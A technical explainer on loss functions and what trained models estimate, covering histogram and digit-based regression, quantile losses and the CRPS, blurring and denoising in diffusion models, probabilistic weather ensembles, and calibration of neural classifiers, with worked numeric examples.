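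They conclude that the histogram loss is easier to optimise. Its gradient at each output is the predicted probability minus the target probability, which is always between −1 and 1, while the gradient of squared error grows with the error. The follow-up supports this with an experiment on a noise-free sine curve. Imani and colleagues trained networks on 500 points of the curve and measured the error on the same points, so limited data could not cause a difference. Adding 10 to every target slowed training with squared error but had no effect on HL-Gauss.

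### Bins in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. Many such programs contain a value network, which estimates the average total reward that will follow an action. Unlike in ordinary regression, the network's training targets are calculated partly from its own estimates, so they shift as it learns. In *Stop Regressing*, Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024) replaced squared error with HL-Gauss in several value networks. Performance rose by about 30% on Atari games with a mixture-of-experts network, by 40% on the word game Wordle and by 67% on simulated robot grasping. On one set of Atari variants, larger networks did worse than smaller ones when trained with squared error, but slightly better when trained with HL-Gauss.

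Their control experiments narrow down the cause:

- Keeping the softmax output but training it with squared error brought no gain, so the cross-entropy matters.
- A "two-hot" target splits its probability between the two nearest bin centres so that the mean is exact. For instance, 22 becomes 0.6 on 20 and 0.4 on 25. In ordinary Atari training this did worse than squared error.
- A method that models the actual distribution of future rewards did worse than HL-Gauss, which only blurs a single number.
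- When the researchers switched off the random repetition of actions in the games, HL-Gauss and squared error performed about equally well.
- When the network only had to evaluate a fixed way of playing, so that its targets shifted less, most of the gain disappeared.

Minimising the expected loss gives the same predicted mean for the two-hot target as for squared error, and a mean within half a bin of it for HL-Gauss. The differences must therefore come from how noise and shifting targets affect training, and the last two results support this. Unlike Imani and White, Farebrother and colleagues found that HL-Gauss produced better features. A new linear value function performed best when trained on frozen features from HL-Gauss. The two findings needn't conflict, because features have to remain useful for later targets in reinforcement learning but not in ordinary regression.

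### Numbers written as digits

Language models produce numbers one token at a time. Song and Bahri (2025), in *Decoding-based Regression*, studied this as a regression method, using a small network that outputs digits. With three decimal digits, the network can distinguish 1,000 bins while outputting one of only ten digits at each step.

If the network writes delivery times as 010, 020, 030 and 120, the first digit should be 0 with probability 0.9. After a 0, the second should be 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 4/9, 3/9 and 2/9. The last digit is always 0, so 010 has the correct probability, 0.9 × 4/9 × 1 = 0.4. The loss is the sum of the digits' cross-entropies, which equals minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole number. Token-by-token training is therefore maximum likelihood for a very fine histogram.

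Finer bins need more data. For a smooth density on the interval from 0 to 1, Song and Bahri prove that the expected squared error of a k-bit histogram with N samples is about

c/4^k + 2^k/N

where c depends on how steep the density is. Each further bit divides the error from coarse bins by four and doubles the error from having few samples per bin. For a Gaussian shape and 16,384 samples, the best k was about 5, which means 32 bins. With only 1,024 samples and more than nine bits, an ordinary histogram followed the formula but the digit network did better, perhaps because it tends to learn smooth distributions.

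The table compares the average NLL on new cases from four of their data sets. Lower is better.

| Data set | Mixture density network | Histogram | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.05 | 1.67 | 0.21 |
| Housing | 0.22 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| Bike | 4.59 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Kin 40K | 7.49 | 0.39 | 0.12 |

The mixture was sometimes the best and sometimes by far the worst. The digit network never went above 0.7 on any data set. On ordinary prediction tasks, it was about as good as a network with a single output, and better in most cases.

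Cross-entropy on digits doesn't depend on numerical distance. If the true time is 20 minutes, moving probability from 20 to 21 raises the loss as much as moving it to 920. This doesn't affect the population minimiser, but it matters for an imperfect model, especially one that writes numbers with an exponent. If the model has the distribution of delivery times right except for a probability of 0.001 that the exponent is four too high, its mean is about 308 minutes instead of 28, though its median is still 20. Song and Bahri reduced such errors by training the network to write each number several times and taking a majority vote on each digit.

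Another solution is to report the median, as *Regression Language Models for Code* (2025) does with 128 sampled numbers in one of its tests. A few samples with wrong exponents have little effect on the median, but for a skewed target the median differs from the mean. In this example, the mean is 28 minutes and the median is 20.

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Token-level Supervision*, added reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for the whole number instead of each token. Their model predicted more accurately than models with token-level training alone or ordinary regression outputs. But if the reward is minus the squared error, a model that samples from the true distribution gets a lower average reward than one that always writes the mean, so with unlimited training the model would lose the distribution and write only the mean.

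### Quantile outputs

A network can also output many quantiles at once and train each with its own pinball loss. The sum of these losses, over a fine grid of levels, has a close connection to a score for whole distributions. Waghmare and Ziegel define the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, as

∫ (F(t) − 1[y ≤ t])² dt

where F(t) is the predicted probability that the target is at most t. It is the Brier score for "at most t", added up over every threshold t, and it equals twice the average pinball loss over all levels. The CRPS is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean. For kind-A orders, the true distribution has an expected CRPS of 12.6 minutes, and a forecast that puts all its probability on 20 minutes has one of 16.

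Both kinds of output appear in recent general-purpose models. The tabular model that Hollmann and colleagues published in Nature in 2025 predicts a histogram. Chronos, a forecasting model that Amazon researchers released in 2024, cuts the values of a time series into bins and trains on them with cross-entropy, like a language model. A later version, Chronos-Bolt, outputs quantiles directly.

In *Text-to-Distribution Prediction with Quantile Tokens and Neighbor Context*, Zhu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) adapted language models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict 99 quantiles from a text. For Airbnb listings, the models predicted the price, and for questions on the programming site Stack Overflow, they predicted the time until an answer. The researchers added 99 special tokens to the end of the text, and the model calculated each quantile from its own token. The input also included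 similar texts with their known distributions.

Each training text came with several observed outcomes, so the targets were quantiles of small samples, and pinball loss gives the wrong quantiles on such targets. Suppose each text has 100 outcomes from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. The true 0.9 quantile is 12.8 minutes above the mean, but the sample 0.9 quantiles scatter around it with a standard deviation of about 1.7 minutes. Minimizing pinball loss at level 0.9 gives the 0.9 quantile of these estimates, which is about 15.0 minutes above the mean. Minimizing absolute error gives their median, which is close to the correct 12.8. Using pinball loss to train all 99 outputs on the sample median alone would be even worse. The output for the 0.9 quantile would be only 1.6 minutes above the median, because medians of 100 outcomes vary so little. Zhu and colleagues' experiments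 ranked the three losses in the same order as this analysis.

With the smallest model, the special tokens lowered the average percentage error from 29.3 to 27.2 and made the 90% intervals about a quarter as wide. Narrower intervals are an improvement only if they still contain about 90% of outcomes, and the CRPS takes this into account. A skill score based on the CRPS, where higher is better, rose from 0.459 to 0.468 for the smallest model, stayed at 0.470 for the one with 4 billion parameters and fell from 0.480 to 0.470 for the one with 8 billion.

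### Choosing the summary after training

When a model predicts the whole distribution, each user can calculate the summary they need, such as a mean, a quantile or the probability of a late delivery.

Errors in the predicted distribution affect some summaries more than others. A little probability in the wrong place hardly moves the median, but it can make the mean badly wrong, as the misplaced exponent did. A user who knows they need only one particular summary may therefore do better to train with a loss designed for it.

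Models that generate digits usually provide samples instead of a list of probabilities, which adds random error. The average of 128 samples for a kind-A order has a standard error of 2.8 minutes, even if the model is perfect. A customer who asks a language model for the delivery time once gets a single sample, which is a much worse forecast. Its expected squared error is 1,992, twice the variance, because both the sample and the real delivery time vary around the mean.

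## 2015 to 2026: conditional means in image, diffusion and weather models

The networks in the last section predicted a distribution for a single number. An image consists of thousands of numbers, and there are too many possible images to give each its own bin. The simplest alternative is a network that outputs one image and is trained on the squared errors of all its pixels. The output that minimises the expected error is the average of all the images that could go with the input, which is usually blurred. Diffusion models, which generate most AI images, are built from such averages but still produce sharp pictures.

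### Blur as an average

If a pixel is equally likely to be black (0) or white (255), the output with the lowest expected squared error is 127.5, a grey that never occurs. If a white line one pixel wide lies in one of five neighbouring columns of a black image, each with probability 0.2, minimising squared error gives a dark grey band five pixels wide, with a value of 51 in every column. Minimising absolute error gives the median of each pixel, which is 0, so the line disappears.

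The grey band looks wrong, but its expected squared error is 52,020 per row of pixels, lower than the black image's 65,025. A sharp line in a randomly chosen column has an expected error of 104,040, twice that of the band, because a misplaced line is wrong in two columns.

Mathieu, Couprie and LeCun (2015) studied this problem in video in *Deep multi-scale video prediction beyond mean square error*. Their networks predicted the next frame from the previous four. Their remedies included an extra loss on the differences between neighbouring pixels and adversarial training, in which a second network learns to distinguish predicted frames from real ones. The second network can easily detect an average of two possible frames, so the first has to produce something sharper.

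The table gives their results for the moving parts of 378 test videos. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures squared error on a logarithmic scale, in decibels (dB). An increase of 3 dB means half the squared error.

| Prediction | PSNR, next frame | Sharpness, next frame | PSNR, frame after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 27.6 | 24.7 | 22.5 |
| Absolute error | 28.7 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
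| Absolute error and pixel differences | 29.4 | 25.0 | 24.9 |
| Adversarial training and pixel differences | 31.5 | 25.4 | 28.0 |
| Copy of the last frame | 28.6 | 24.6 | 26.3 |

PSNR measures squared error, so a network close to the conditional mean should have had the best score in the PSNR column. The network trained with squared error instead had the worst, below a copy of the previous frame. It must have been far from its population minimiser, and averaging explains only part of its poor result. The comparison also isn't quite fair, because the adversarial network had extra training on larger pieces of video.

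### Learning to clean images without clean images

Averaging can also be useful. In *Noise2Noise*, Lehtinen, Munkberg and colleagues (2018) trained networks to remove noise from photographs without showing them any clean ones. The input was one noisy version of a picture and the target was another noisy version of the same picture.

This works because the conditional mean of the targets minimizes squared error, and adding noise that averages zero and is independent of the input doesn't change that mean. If both versions had the same noise, the network could reach zero loss by copying its input.

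The noise had a standard deviation of 25, so the average loss on noisy targets could not fall below the noise variance, 625. The trained network's squared error against the clean pictures was only about 45.

| Corruption | PSNR, clean targets | PSNR, corrupted targets |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 25 | 31.63 | 31.61 |
| Poisson noise, as in low light | 30.59 | 30.57 |
| Half of the pixels missing | 31.85 | 32.02 |
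| Brain scans with 10% of the frequencies | 31.77 | 31.74 |
| Computer graphics with few light paths | 31.83 | about 31.3 |

For the first three corruptions, established methods that need no clean targets scored 0.7 to 2.2 dB lower. In the brain-scan test, a program kept each frequency of the image with a known probability and divided the kept ones by that probability, so that the average equaled the true value. This was simulated on finished images, and real scanners sample frequencies differently. In the graphics test, the network trained on noisy targets needed twice as much training to match the one trained on clean targets, but each noisy target took about a two-thousandth as long to produce as a clean one.

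For the same number of exposures, training on noisy targets can give better results than training on clean ones. Suppose a clean photograph requires 19 noisy exposures. Then 2,000 exposures yield either 100 noisy–clean pairs or two noisy versions each of 1,000 scenes. Lehtinen and colleagues found that the second option gave clearly better results. The improvement was larger than the few tenths of a decibel they gained by keeping the 100 scenes and pairing up each scene's 20 exposures in every possible way. But two exactly aligned exposures of the same scene are often hard to get, as *Lightweight Data-Free Denoising for Detail-Preserving Biomedical Image Restoration* (2025) points out for biomedical imaging.

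### Matching the loss to the corruption

Some corruption doesn't average out. Suppose a pixel's true value is 200, and a program replaces a share of such pixels with random values between 0 and 255. If the input shows clearly that the value should be 200, the three summaries of the corrupted targets are:

| Share replaced | Mean | Median | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 182 | 200 | 200 |
| 70% | 149 | 182 | 200 |

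Lehtinen and colleagues used absolute error to remove random text printed over photographs, because most pixels kept their original colour. Squared error shifted the result towards the average colour of the text. For images in which some pixels were replaced by random values, they used |f − y|^γ and lowered γ from 2 to 0 during training, which approximately finds the mode. This still worked when 90% of the pixels were random. According to the theory of elicitable summaries, no loss can find the mode of every continuous distribution, but here the correct value is a spike above a flat background.

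Computer graphics posed a different problem. A few extremely bright pixels dominated the squared error, and training did not converge. Compressing the brightness of the targets first, as a screen does, made the images too dark, for the same reason that training on log time underestimates the mean delivery time. Dividing the squared error by the squared output would also change the target, because the network could lower its loss by raising its output. Lehtinen and colleagues did divide by the squared output (plus a small constant), but treated the divisor as fixed when computing gradients. The slope is then proportional to

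(f − y)/(f + 0.01)²

which averages zero only at the mean. Apart from the 0.01, this is the slope of the gamma deviance.

### What a diffusion model's denoiser estimates

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing it in many steps. For training, a program adds Gaussian noise of known strength σ to a clean image c, which gives a noisy image z. The network receives z and σ and has to return c. (Many models return the noise instead, which amounts to the same thing, because z minus the noise is c.) *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (2026) gives the unique minimiser of the usual squared-error loss as

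D(z) = E[c | z]

the average of all clean images that could have led to z, weighted by their probability.

Consider a single pixel whose clean value is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and let σ = 1. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the clean value was +1 is

e^(−(z−1)²/2) / (e^(−(z−1)²/2) + e^(−(z+1)²/2)) = 1/(1 + e^(−2z))

At z = 0.5 this probability is 0.73, so the best output is 0.73 × 1 + 0.27 × (−1) = 0.46. For any z, the best output is tanh(z). Like the grey pixel, 0.46 never occurs as a clean value.

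### Tweedie's formula

The conditional mean also reveals in which direction images become more probable. Let p_σ(z) be the density of noisy values. It is the average of Gaussian curves centred on the possible clean values, and the slope of each curve at z is its height times (c − z)/σ². Averaging these slopes gives the slope of p_σ. After division by p_σ(z), each clean value has exactly the weight p(c|z), so

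d/dz log p_σ(z) = (E[c | z] − z)/σ²

or, rearranged,

E[c | z] = z + σ² × d/dz log p_σ(z)

This is Tweedie's formula. *A noise-corrected Langevin algorithm and sampling by half-denoising* (2024) traces it to a 1956 publication by Herbert Robbins, who credited it to Maurice Tweedie, and to independent work by Koichi Miyasawa in 1961. For images, the slope becomes a gradient with one component per pixel. This gradient is called the score in the diffusion literature. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the formula as nudging the noisy image in the direction of the score.

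Nobody can write down the density of photographs, but ordinary regression with squared error can estimate the gradient of its logarithm, the score, at every noise level. For the pixel above, at z = 0.5 and σ = 1, the score is 0.46 − 0.5 = −0.04. It points towards zero because this much noise merges the curves around −1 and +1 into a single peak there. With σ = 0.5, the denoiser outputs tanh(0.5/0.25) = 0.96, and the score is (0.96 − 0.5)/0.25 = 1.9, which points towards +1.

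### How many averages make a sharp sample

In one step, the sampling program reduces the noise from σ to a lower level s. A simple rule keeps the denoiser's guess and shrinks the rest in proportion:

new z = D(z) + (s/σ) × (z − D(z))

The table follows the pixel from z = 0.5 at σ = 1 down to zero noise. For any σ, its denoiser is tanh(z/σ²).

| Noise σ | Current value z | Denoiser's guess |
|---|---|---|
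| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| 0.4 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1.00 | – |

A single step from σ = 1 to zero would have given the blurred answer, 0.46. The five smaller steps end at 1.00, one of the two clean values. Each guess is still a conditional mean, but the later ones condition on a less noisy value, which leaves less uncertainty to average over. A start at −0.5 would have ended at −1, so starting points distributed symmetrically around zero produce both clean values equally often. A denoiser trained with squared error therefore produces samples from the right distribution if it is accurate at every noise level and the steps are small enough.

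### The exact minimiser would copy its training images

Because a real training set is finite, the function with the lowest training loss can differ from the population minimiser. Suppose the clean values follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the training set contains just two of them, −1 and +1. The population minimiser is z/(1 + σ²), but the function with the lowest loss on the training set is tanh(z/σ²), as before. At z = 0.5 and σ = 0.2, this function outputs 1.00 instead of the correct 0.48. A model that learned it exactly would generate only −1 and +1.

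With N training images, the exact minimiser is a weighted average of them, with weights proportional to

exp(−‖z − cᵢ‖²/(2σ²))

where ‖z − cᵢ‖ is the distance from z to training image i. As σ falls, the nearest image gets practically all the weight. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) describes the result as essentially nearest-neighbour retrieval from the training data. More data hardly helps. The number of training images would have to grow exponentially with the number of pixels before the exact minimiser stopped copying.

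Useful diffusion models therefore cannot fully minimize their training loss. Large image generators such as Stable Diffusion reproduce some of their training images, but most of their output is new. Researchers have proposed several explanations, mostly involving the network's architecture and how long it is trained.

### Local averages

In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) derived the function with the lowest squared error under two restrictions of convolutional networks. Such a network computes each output pixel from a limited neighbourhood of the input, and it applies the same rule at every position. The derived function estimates each clean pixel by comparing the noisy patch around it with all patches of that size in the training images, wherever they occur, and averaging their central pixels.

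The restricted minimiser is still a conditional mean, but of one pixel given the surrounding noisy patch, instead of the whole image given the whole noisy image. Distant parts of a picture can therefore follow different training images. In the simplest example, the training set is one black and one white image. The unrestricted minimiser can generate only those two, but with patches of 3 × 3 pixels, the restricted one generates a huge number of black-and-white patterns, in which each pixel has the majority colour of its patch.

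Kamb and Ganguli then started their formula and the trained networks from the same noise and compared the resulting images pixel by pixel. They set the patch size from measurements on the networks. For the best architecture on each of four sets of small images, the median r² was between 0.94 and 0.96. The formula also reproduced typical mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. In the last steps the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the image develops into a leg without information about how many legs there are elsewhere.

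Many image generators also have attention layers, which connect distant parts of the picture. For one such network, the median r² fell to 0.77. That was still well above the 0.48 for the exact minimiser, which only copies training images, but other explanations remain possible.

### Stopping before the copies appear

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained networks on 128 to 32,768 small greyscale portraits and checked the generated faces at many points during training. They counted a generated face as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

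With a network of 4 million parameters, the generated faces reached their best quality after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copies of training images appeared later, after about 300 steps per training image, which is roughly 300,000 steps for 1,024 images and nearly 10 million for 32,768. Stopping training between these two points produces good new faces. Wider networks reached both points sooner.

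Networks start copying training images late in training because they learn smooth functions first. At low noise, the exact minimiser changes abruptly between the neighbourhoods of different training images, while the population minimiser is much smoother. A network comes close to the smooth function early on and needs far longer to learn the jumps. Larger training sets delayed copying in the same way even when every step used the whole training set, so the delay is not merely due to the network seeing each image less often.

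These findings limit how much architecture alone can explain, since the same convolutional network generated new faces early in training and copies later. But Bonnaire and colleagues expect that, with a large enough training set, a network of a given size could not represent the exact minimiser and would never copy, however long it trained. Both explanations can therefore be right for different amounts of data.

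Later work examines where the trained denoiser differs from the exact minimiser. *Selective Underfitting in Diffusion Models* (2025) compares networks of four sizes and finds that larger networks differ more from the minimiser than smaller ones do only on inputs outside the region that the noisy training images cover. A model can therefore fit its training loss better as it grows and still generate new images, because sampling passes through inputs that the loss did not cover. In *Beyond Sample Copying*, Kaiser and Kollmann (2026) find that as training continued and models grew, the models' intermediate predictions during sampling became relatively closer to the training data, a kind of overfitting that a check for exact copies would miss.

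### Weather maps that fade with time

The same averaging problem occurs in weather models. Suppose a storm with winds of 30 metres per second will hit one of five coastal towns, each with probability 0.2, and the wind in the other four will be 5. The conditional mean is 10 metres per second in every town, so the forecast would not trigger a storm warning set at 25, although a storm is certain. One day ahead, the storm's path may be clear, and the mean then shows the storm at full strength. Ten days ahead, the storm could take many paths, and averaging over them gives a smoother map with weaker extremes.

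*GraphCast* (2022), a model from Google DeepMind, was trained on squared error. It predicts the weather six hours ahead and feeds each prediction back in as the next input. The possible outcomes differ little over six hours, so averaging them causes little smoothing, but the training also included the errors after several steps, which favours smoother maps. Lee (2026), in *AI 기상예측 모델, 슈퍼컴퓨터 예보를 넘어섰나*, reports that GraphCast beat HRES, the main physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), on more than 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time.

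Smoothing can account for part of such a lead. HRES computes a single sharp forecast, and forecasting a sharp storm in the wrong town gives a larger squared error than forecasting a faint one in all five towns. GraphCast's supplement therefore also examines how the comparison changes after optimal blurring.

### From one forecast to an ensemble

Weather services have long represented uncertainty with an ensemble, a set of forecasts that each show one possible future. The average of these forecasts approximates the conditional mean, and the share with a storm in a given town estimates the probability of a storm there.

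*GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and Alet, 2023) produces ensembles with a diffusion model. The model's denoiser turns noise into one possible state of the atmosphere 12 hours later. GenCast makes a 15-day forecast in 8 minutes. In the published version, it beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 targets.

A diffusion model has to run its network many times for each forecast step. A cheaper method trains a network with random inputs directly on the CRPS, the proper score for whole distributions from the last section. If two members predict x₁ and x₂ and the outcome is y, an unbiased estimate of the score is

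½|x₁ − y| + ½|x₂ − y| − ½|x₁ − x₂|

The first two terms pull both members towards the outcome, and the last keeps them apart. For the pixel that is equally likely to be 0 or 255, two members that always predict 127.5 have a loss of 127.5. If each member independently predicts 0 or 255 with equal probability, the average loss is 63.75, so the blurred prediction no longer gives the lowest loss.

A weakness of this estimate is that if x₁ is exactly right, the loss is zero wherever x₂ lies. ECMWF's *AIFS-CRPS* (2024) uses the "almost fair" CRPS, a slightly different version that avoids such degenerate cases. The resulting model outperformed ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for most variables and lead times.

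The score is also computed separately at each location, so ensembles that differ in how locations depend on one another can score the same. An ensemble that gave each of the five towns a storm independently, with probability 0.2, would have a perfect expected CRPS, but 33% of its members would have no storm and 26% would have storms in more than one town. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) designed their model, FGN, to reduce this risk. Each member receives only 32 random numbers per step, and these affect the whole globe at once, so the network cannot easily change the weather in one town without changing it in the others. In most cases they examined, FGN also reproduced the dependence between locations better than GenCast did, and it made a forecast eight times as fast.

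| Model | Training loss | Compared with | Share of targets on which it was better |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | Squared error | HRES | over 90% |
| GenCast | Squared error on denoising | ECMWF's physics ensemble | 97.2% |
| FGN | CRPS | GenCast | 99.9% |
| Astra | CRPS | ECMWF's physics ensemble | 98% |

These shares measure how often a model won, not by how much. FGN's average improvement over GenCast was 6.5%. *Efficient probabilistic weather forecasting at quarter-degree resolution* (Choi and Hong, October 2026) presented Astra, which is about as accurate as GenCast but cost a tenth as much to train. Astra produces fifty 15-day forecasts in 34 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

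### Ensembles in daily use

ECMWF began running a single-forecast AI model, AIFS Single, in February 2025. On 1 July it added a 51-member ensemble trained with the CRPS, explaining that users gain much more from the full range of scenarios (ECMWF, 2025). ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS* notes that the ensemble's members do not show the smoothing seen in AIFS Single, and attributes the difference to the loss.

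Training with a proper scoring rule has not made the ensemble perfectly calibrated. For temperatures about 1.5 kilometres up, ECMWF found that the members differed from one another too much between days 2 and 8, given the error of their average. The members start from slightly different versions of today's weather, and the suspected cause is the size of those differences, which ECMWF took from its physics-based ensemble, rather than the loss. ECMWF reports that the forecasts were up to 25% better than that ensemble's, but worse for some conditions high in the atmosphere.

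Physics-based models are also still better at predicting record-breaking weather. Lee describes a study from May 2026 in which HRES consistently outperformed GraphCast and two other AI models on record heat, cold and wind. Averaging would make these AI models underestimate extremes, but records also lie outside the range of their training data, which would be a problem whatever loss they were trained with. Price and colleagues found that GenCast predicted extreme weather better than ECMWF's ensemble, though extremes are generally easier to predict than records.

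Newer models forecast in finer detail and further ahead. *WeatherNext 3*, which Google released in September 2026, gives hourly forecasts, learns from weather stations as well as gridded data, and predicts rain significantly better than earlier global models. On 4 December, ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) introduced experimental forecasts up to six weeks ahead. At that range the conditional mean is close to the seasonal average in most places, so a useful forecast mainly gives small shifts in the probabilities of warm, cold, wet and dry weeks.

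## 2017 to 2026: how close trained classifiers come to the true probabilities

A classifier can memorise its training labels, much as a diffusion model that minimised its training loss exactly would copy its training images. Suppose the delivery firm's records include each customer's address and the time of the order to the second, so that no two orders share the same input. Of 100 kind-A orders, 30 were late. A flexible network can output 0.99 for each late order and 0.01 for each punctual one. Its training loss is then 0.01, far below the 0.611 it would get by outputting the true probability, 0.3, for every order.

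If the address and the second have no effect on lateness, what the network has learned is useless for predicting new orders. Suppose it outputs 0.99 for 30% of them and 0.01 for the rest, regardless of which will be late. Its average loss on new orders is then 1.94, more than three times the loss from always predicting 0.3. Predicting 0.3 still minimises the expected cross-entropy over the population, but the training loss on these 100 orders is lowest when the network gives every label a probability of 1.

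### Weights that grow without limit

A softmax or sigmoid reaches a probability of exactly 1 only with an infinite score, so training never reaches a minimum on separable data, meaning data that some choice of weights classifies without error. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) analyzes what happens instead for a logistic model, whose score is a weighted sum of the inputs.

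The smallest example has one weight w and two cases, x = 1 with label 1 and x = −1 with label 0. The loss on each case is log(1 + e^(−w)), which keeps falling as w grows. Its slope is −1/(1 + e^w), or about −e^(−w) once w is large. Each step of gradient descent therefore increases w by an amount proportional to e^(−w), so e^w grows in proportion to the number of steps t. This means w grows like log t, and the training loss falls like 1/t. If e^w equals t, the predicted probability of the correct label is 0.9999 after 10,000 steps. If a new case with x = 1 has label 0, its loss is then 9.2, and it keeps growing like log t with further training.

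Soudry and colleagues proved the same growth for any number of weights. They also proved that the direction of the weight vector converges to the one whose boundary is farthest from the nearest training cases. This convergence is very slow, so the predicted classes can keep improving long after the training loss is close to zero. The proof covers gradient descent with small, fixed steps on a linear model, and only special cases of deep networks. Soudry and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained an ordinary convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

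| Epoch | Training loss | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 200 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 0.002 | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 4,000 | 0.00003 | 1.18 | 8.9% |

Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the network's error on held-out images fell while its loss on them more than doubled. Soudry and colleagues advise watching the error and ignoring the rise in the loss. That is good advice for someone who needs only the class, but the rising loss means the predicted probabilities are getting worse.

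### Measuring calibration

When every input appears only once, we can check a model's calibration, but not whether a predicted probability of 0.8 matches the share of late orders among orders with the same input. A model is calibrated if about 80% of the cases to which it assigns a probability of 0.8 belong to the class, and likewise for every other probability.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, made one measure of this popular. It uses only the model's confidence, the probability given to its most likely class. The cases go into bins by confidence, and each bin's average confidence is compared with the share of its cases that the model classified correctly. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. Here is a made-up example with 1,000 cases:

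| Confidence | Cases | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 200 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 300 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.027 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 500 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.050 |

The ECE is 0.081, or 8.1%. This model is overconfident, because its confidence exceeds its accuracy in every bin.

The choice of bins affects the ECE. In a wide bin, overconfident and underconfident cases can cancel, which makes the ECE too low. In a bin with few cases, chance alone creates a gap, which makes the ECE too high. If a perfectly calibrated model assigns a probability of 0.8 to each of 25 cases, the expected gap is about 0.06. With 2,500 cases, it is about 0.006. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that the upward bias is smaller for more accurate models.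 In one group of networks, the more accurate ones looked better or worse calibrated than the others depending on the number of bins.

### Calibrated and still wrong

Calibration is a weaker property than having the correct class probabilities. Orders of kind A are late with probability 0.3, and orders of kind B are never late. Since 70% of orders are of kind A, 21% of all orders are late. A model that assigns every order a 0.21 probability of being late is perfectly calibrated, but that probability is wrong for both kinds.

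Let p be the true probability for a case, f the model's output and c the share of positive cases among all those with the same output. Then

E[(f − p)²] = E[(f − c)²] + E[(c − p)²]

because c is the average of p among cases with the same f, which makes the cross term zero. The first term on the right is the calibration error. The second measures how much the true probability varies among cases that the model treats alike. For the model that always states 0.21, the first term is zero and the second is 0.7 × 0.09² + 0.3 × 0.21² = 0.019.

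On real data, a calibration test can estimate only the first term. A large calibration error therefore means that the outputs are far from the true probabilities, but outputs with a small error may be far from them too.

### Overconfident networks in 2017

A 2005 study found that neural networks were usually well calibrated on two-class problems. Guo and colleagues tested much deeper networks and found most overconfident. ResNet and DenseNet are convolutional networks with connections that skip layers, and LeNet is a small network from the 1990s. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small photographs, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes of larger ones. The last column shows the ECE after a correction called temperature scaling.

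| Data | Network and number of layers | ECE | ECE after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet, 5 | 4.9% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 | 16.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, 110 | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| ImageNet | DenseNet, 161 | 6.3% | 2.0% |
| ImageNet | ResNet, 152 | 5.5% | 1.9% |
| News articles, 20 topics | Averaged word vectors, 3 | 8.0% | 4.1% |
| Reuters news, 8 topics | Averaged word vectors, 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |

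Calibration got worse as networks became deeper or wider. It was also worse with batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network during training, and with less weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Guo and colleagues did not claim to have shown what caused this, but their explanation fits the theory of separable data. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can lower the loss further only by becoming more confident. In one run on CIFAR-100, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the test loss was rising.

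### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides all of a trained network's scores by the same number T before the softmax:

q_k = e^(a_k/T) / (e^(a₁/T) + … + e^(a_K/T))

A T above 1 moves the probabilities closer together, and a T below 1 moves them further apart. With two classes, a predicted probability of 0.98 means odds of 49 to 1. Setting T = 2 takes the square root of the odds, which gives 7 to 1, or a probability of 0.875. The order of the classes stays the same, so the accuracy doesn't change.

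T comes from minimising cross-entropy on held-out cases while the network's weights stay fixed. This is also maximum likelihood, but it fits one parameter to thousands of cases, so the statistical error is tiny. Guo and colleagues also tried matrix scaling, which applies a matrix of weights to the scores. With 100 classes the matrix has about 10,000 parameters, and the correction overfitted, raising the ECE of the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 25.5%.

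Temperature scaling corrected much of the error by adjusting a single number, which suggests that the main fault of these networks was general overconfidence. It can't correct errors that differ between inputs with the same scores, which form the second term of the equation above.

### Newer image models

Four years later, Minderer and colleagues measured 180 image models from 16 families and found that the trend towards overconfidence had not continued. Two of the most accurate families, Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers, neither of which uses convolutions, were also among the best calibrated.

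Minderer and colleagues ruled out two explanations for the improvement. Model size could not explain it, because larger models were slightly worse calibrated within most families. The amount of data used for pretraining, the first round of training on a large general collection, could not explain it either. One ResNet had an ECE of 0.0185 after temperature scaling whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million images or 300 million. They concluded that the architecture probably matters most, but the families differed in many ways at once, so this is weak evidence for any particular feature.

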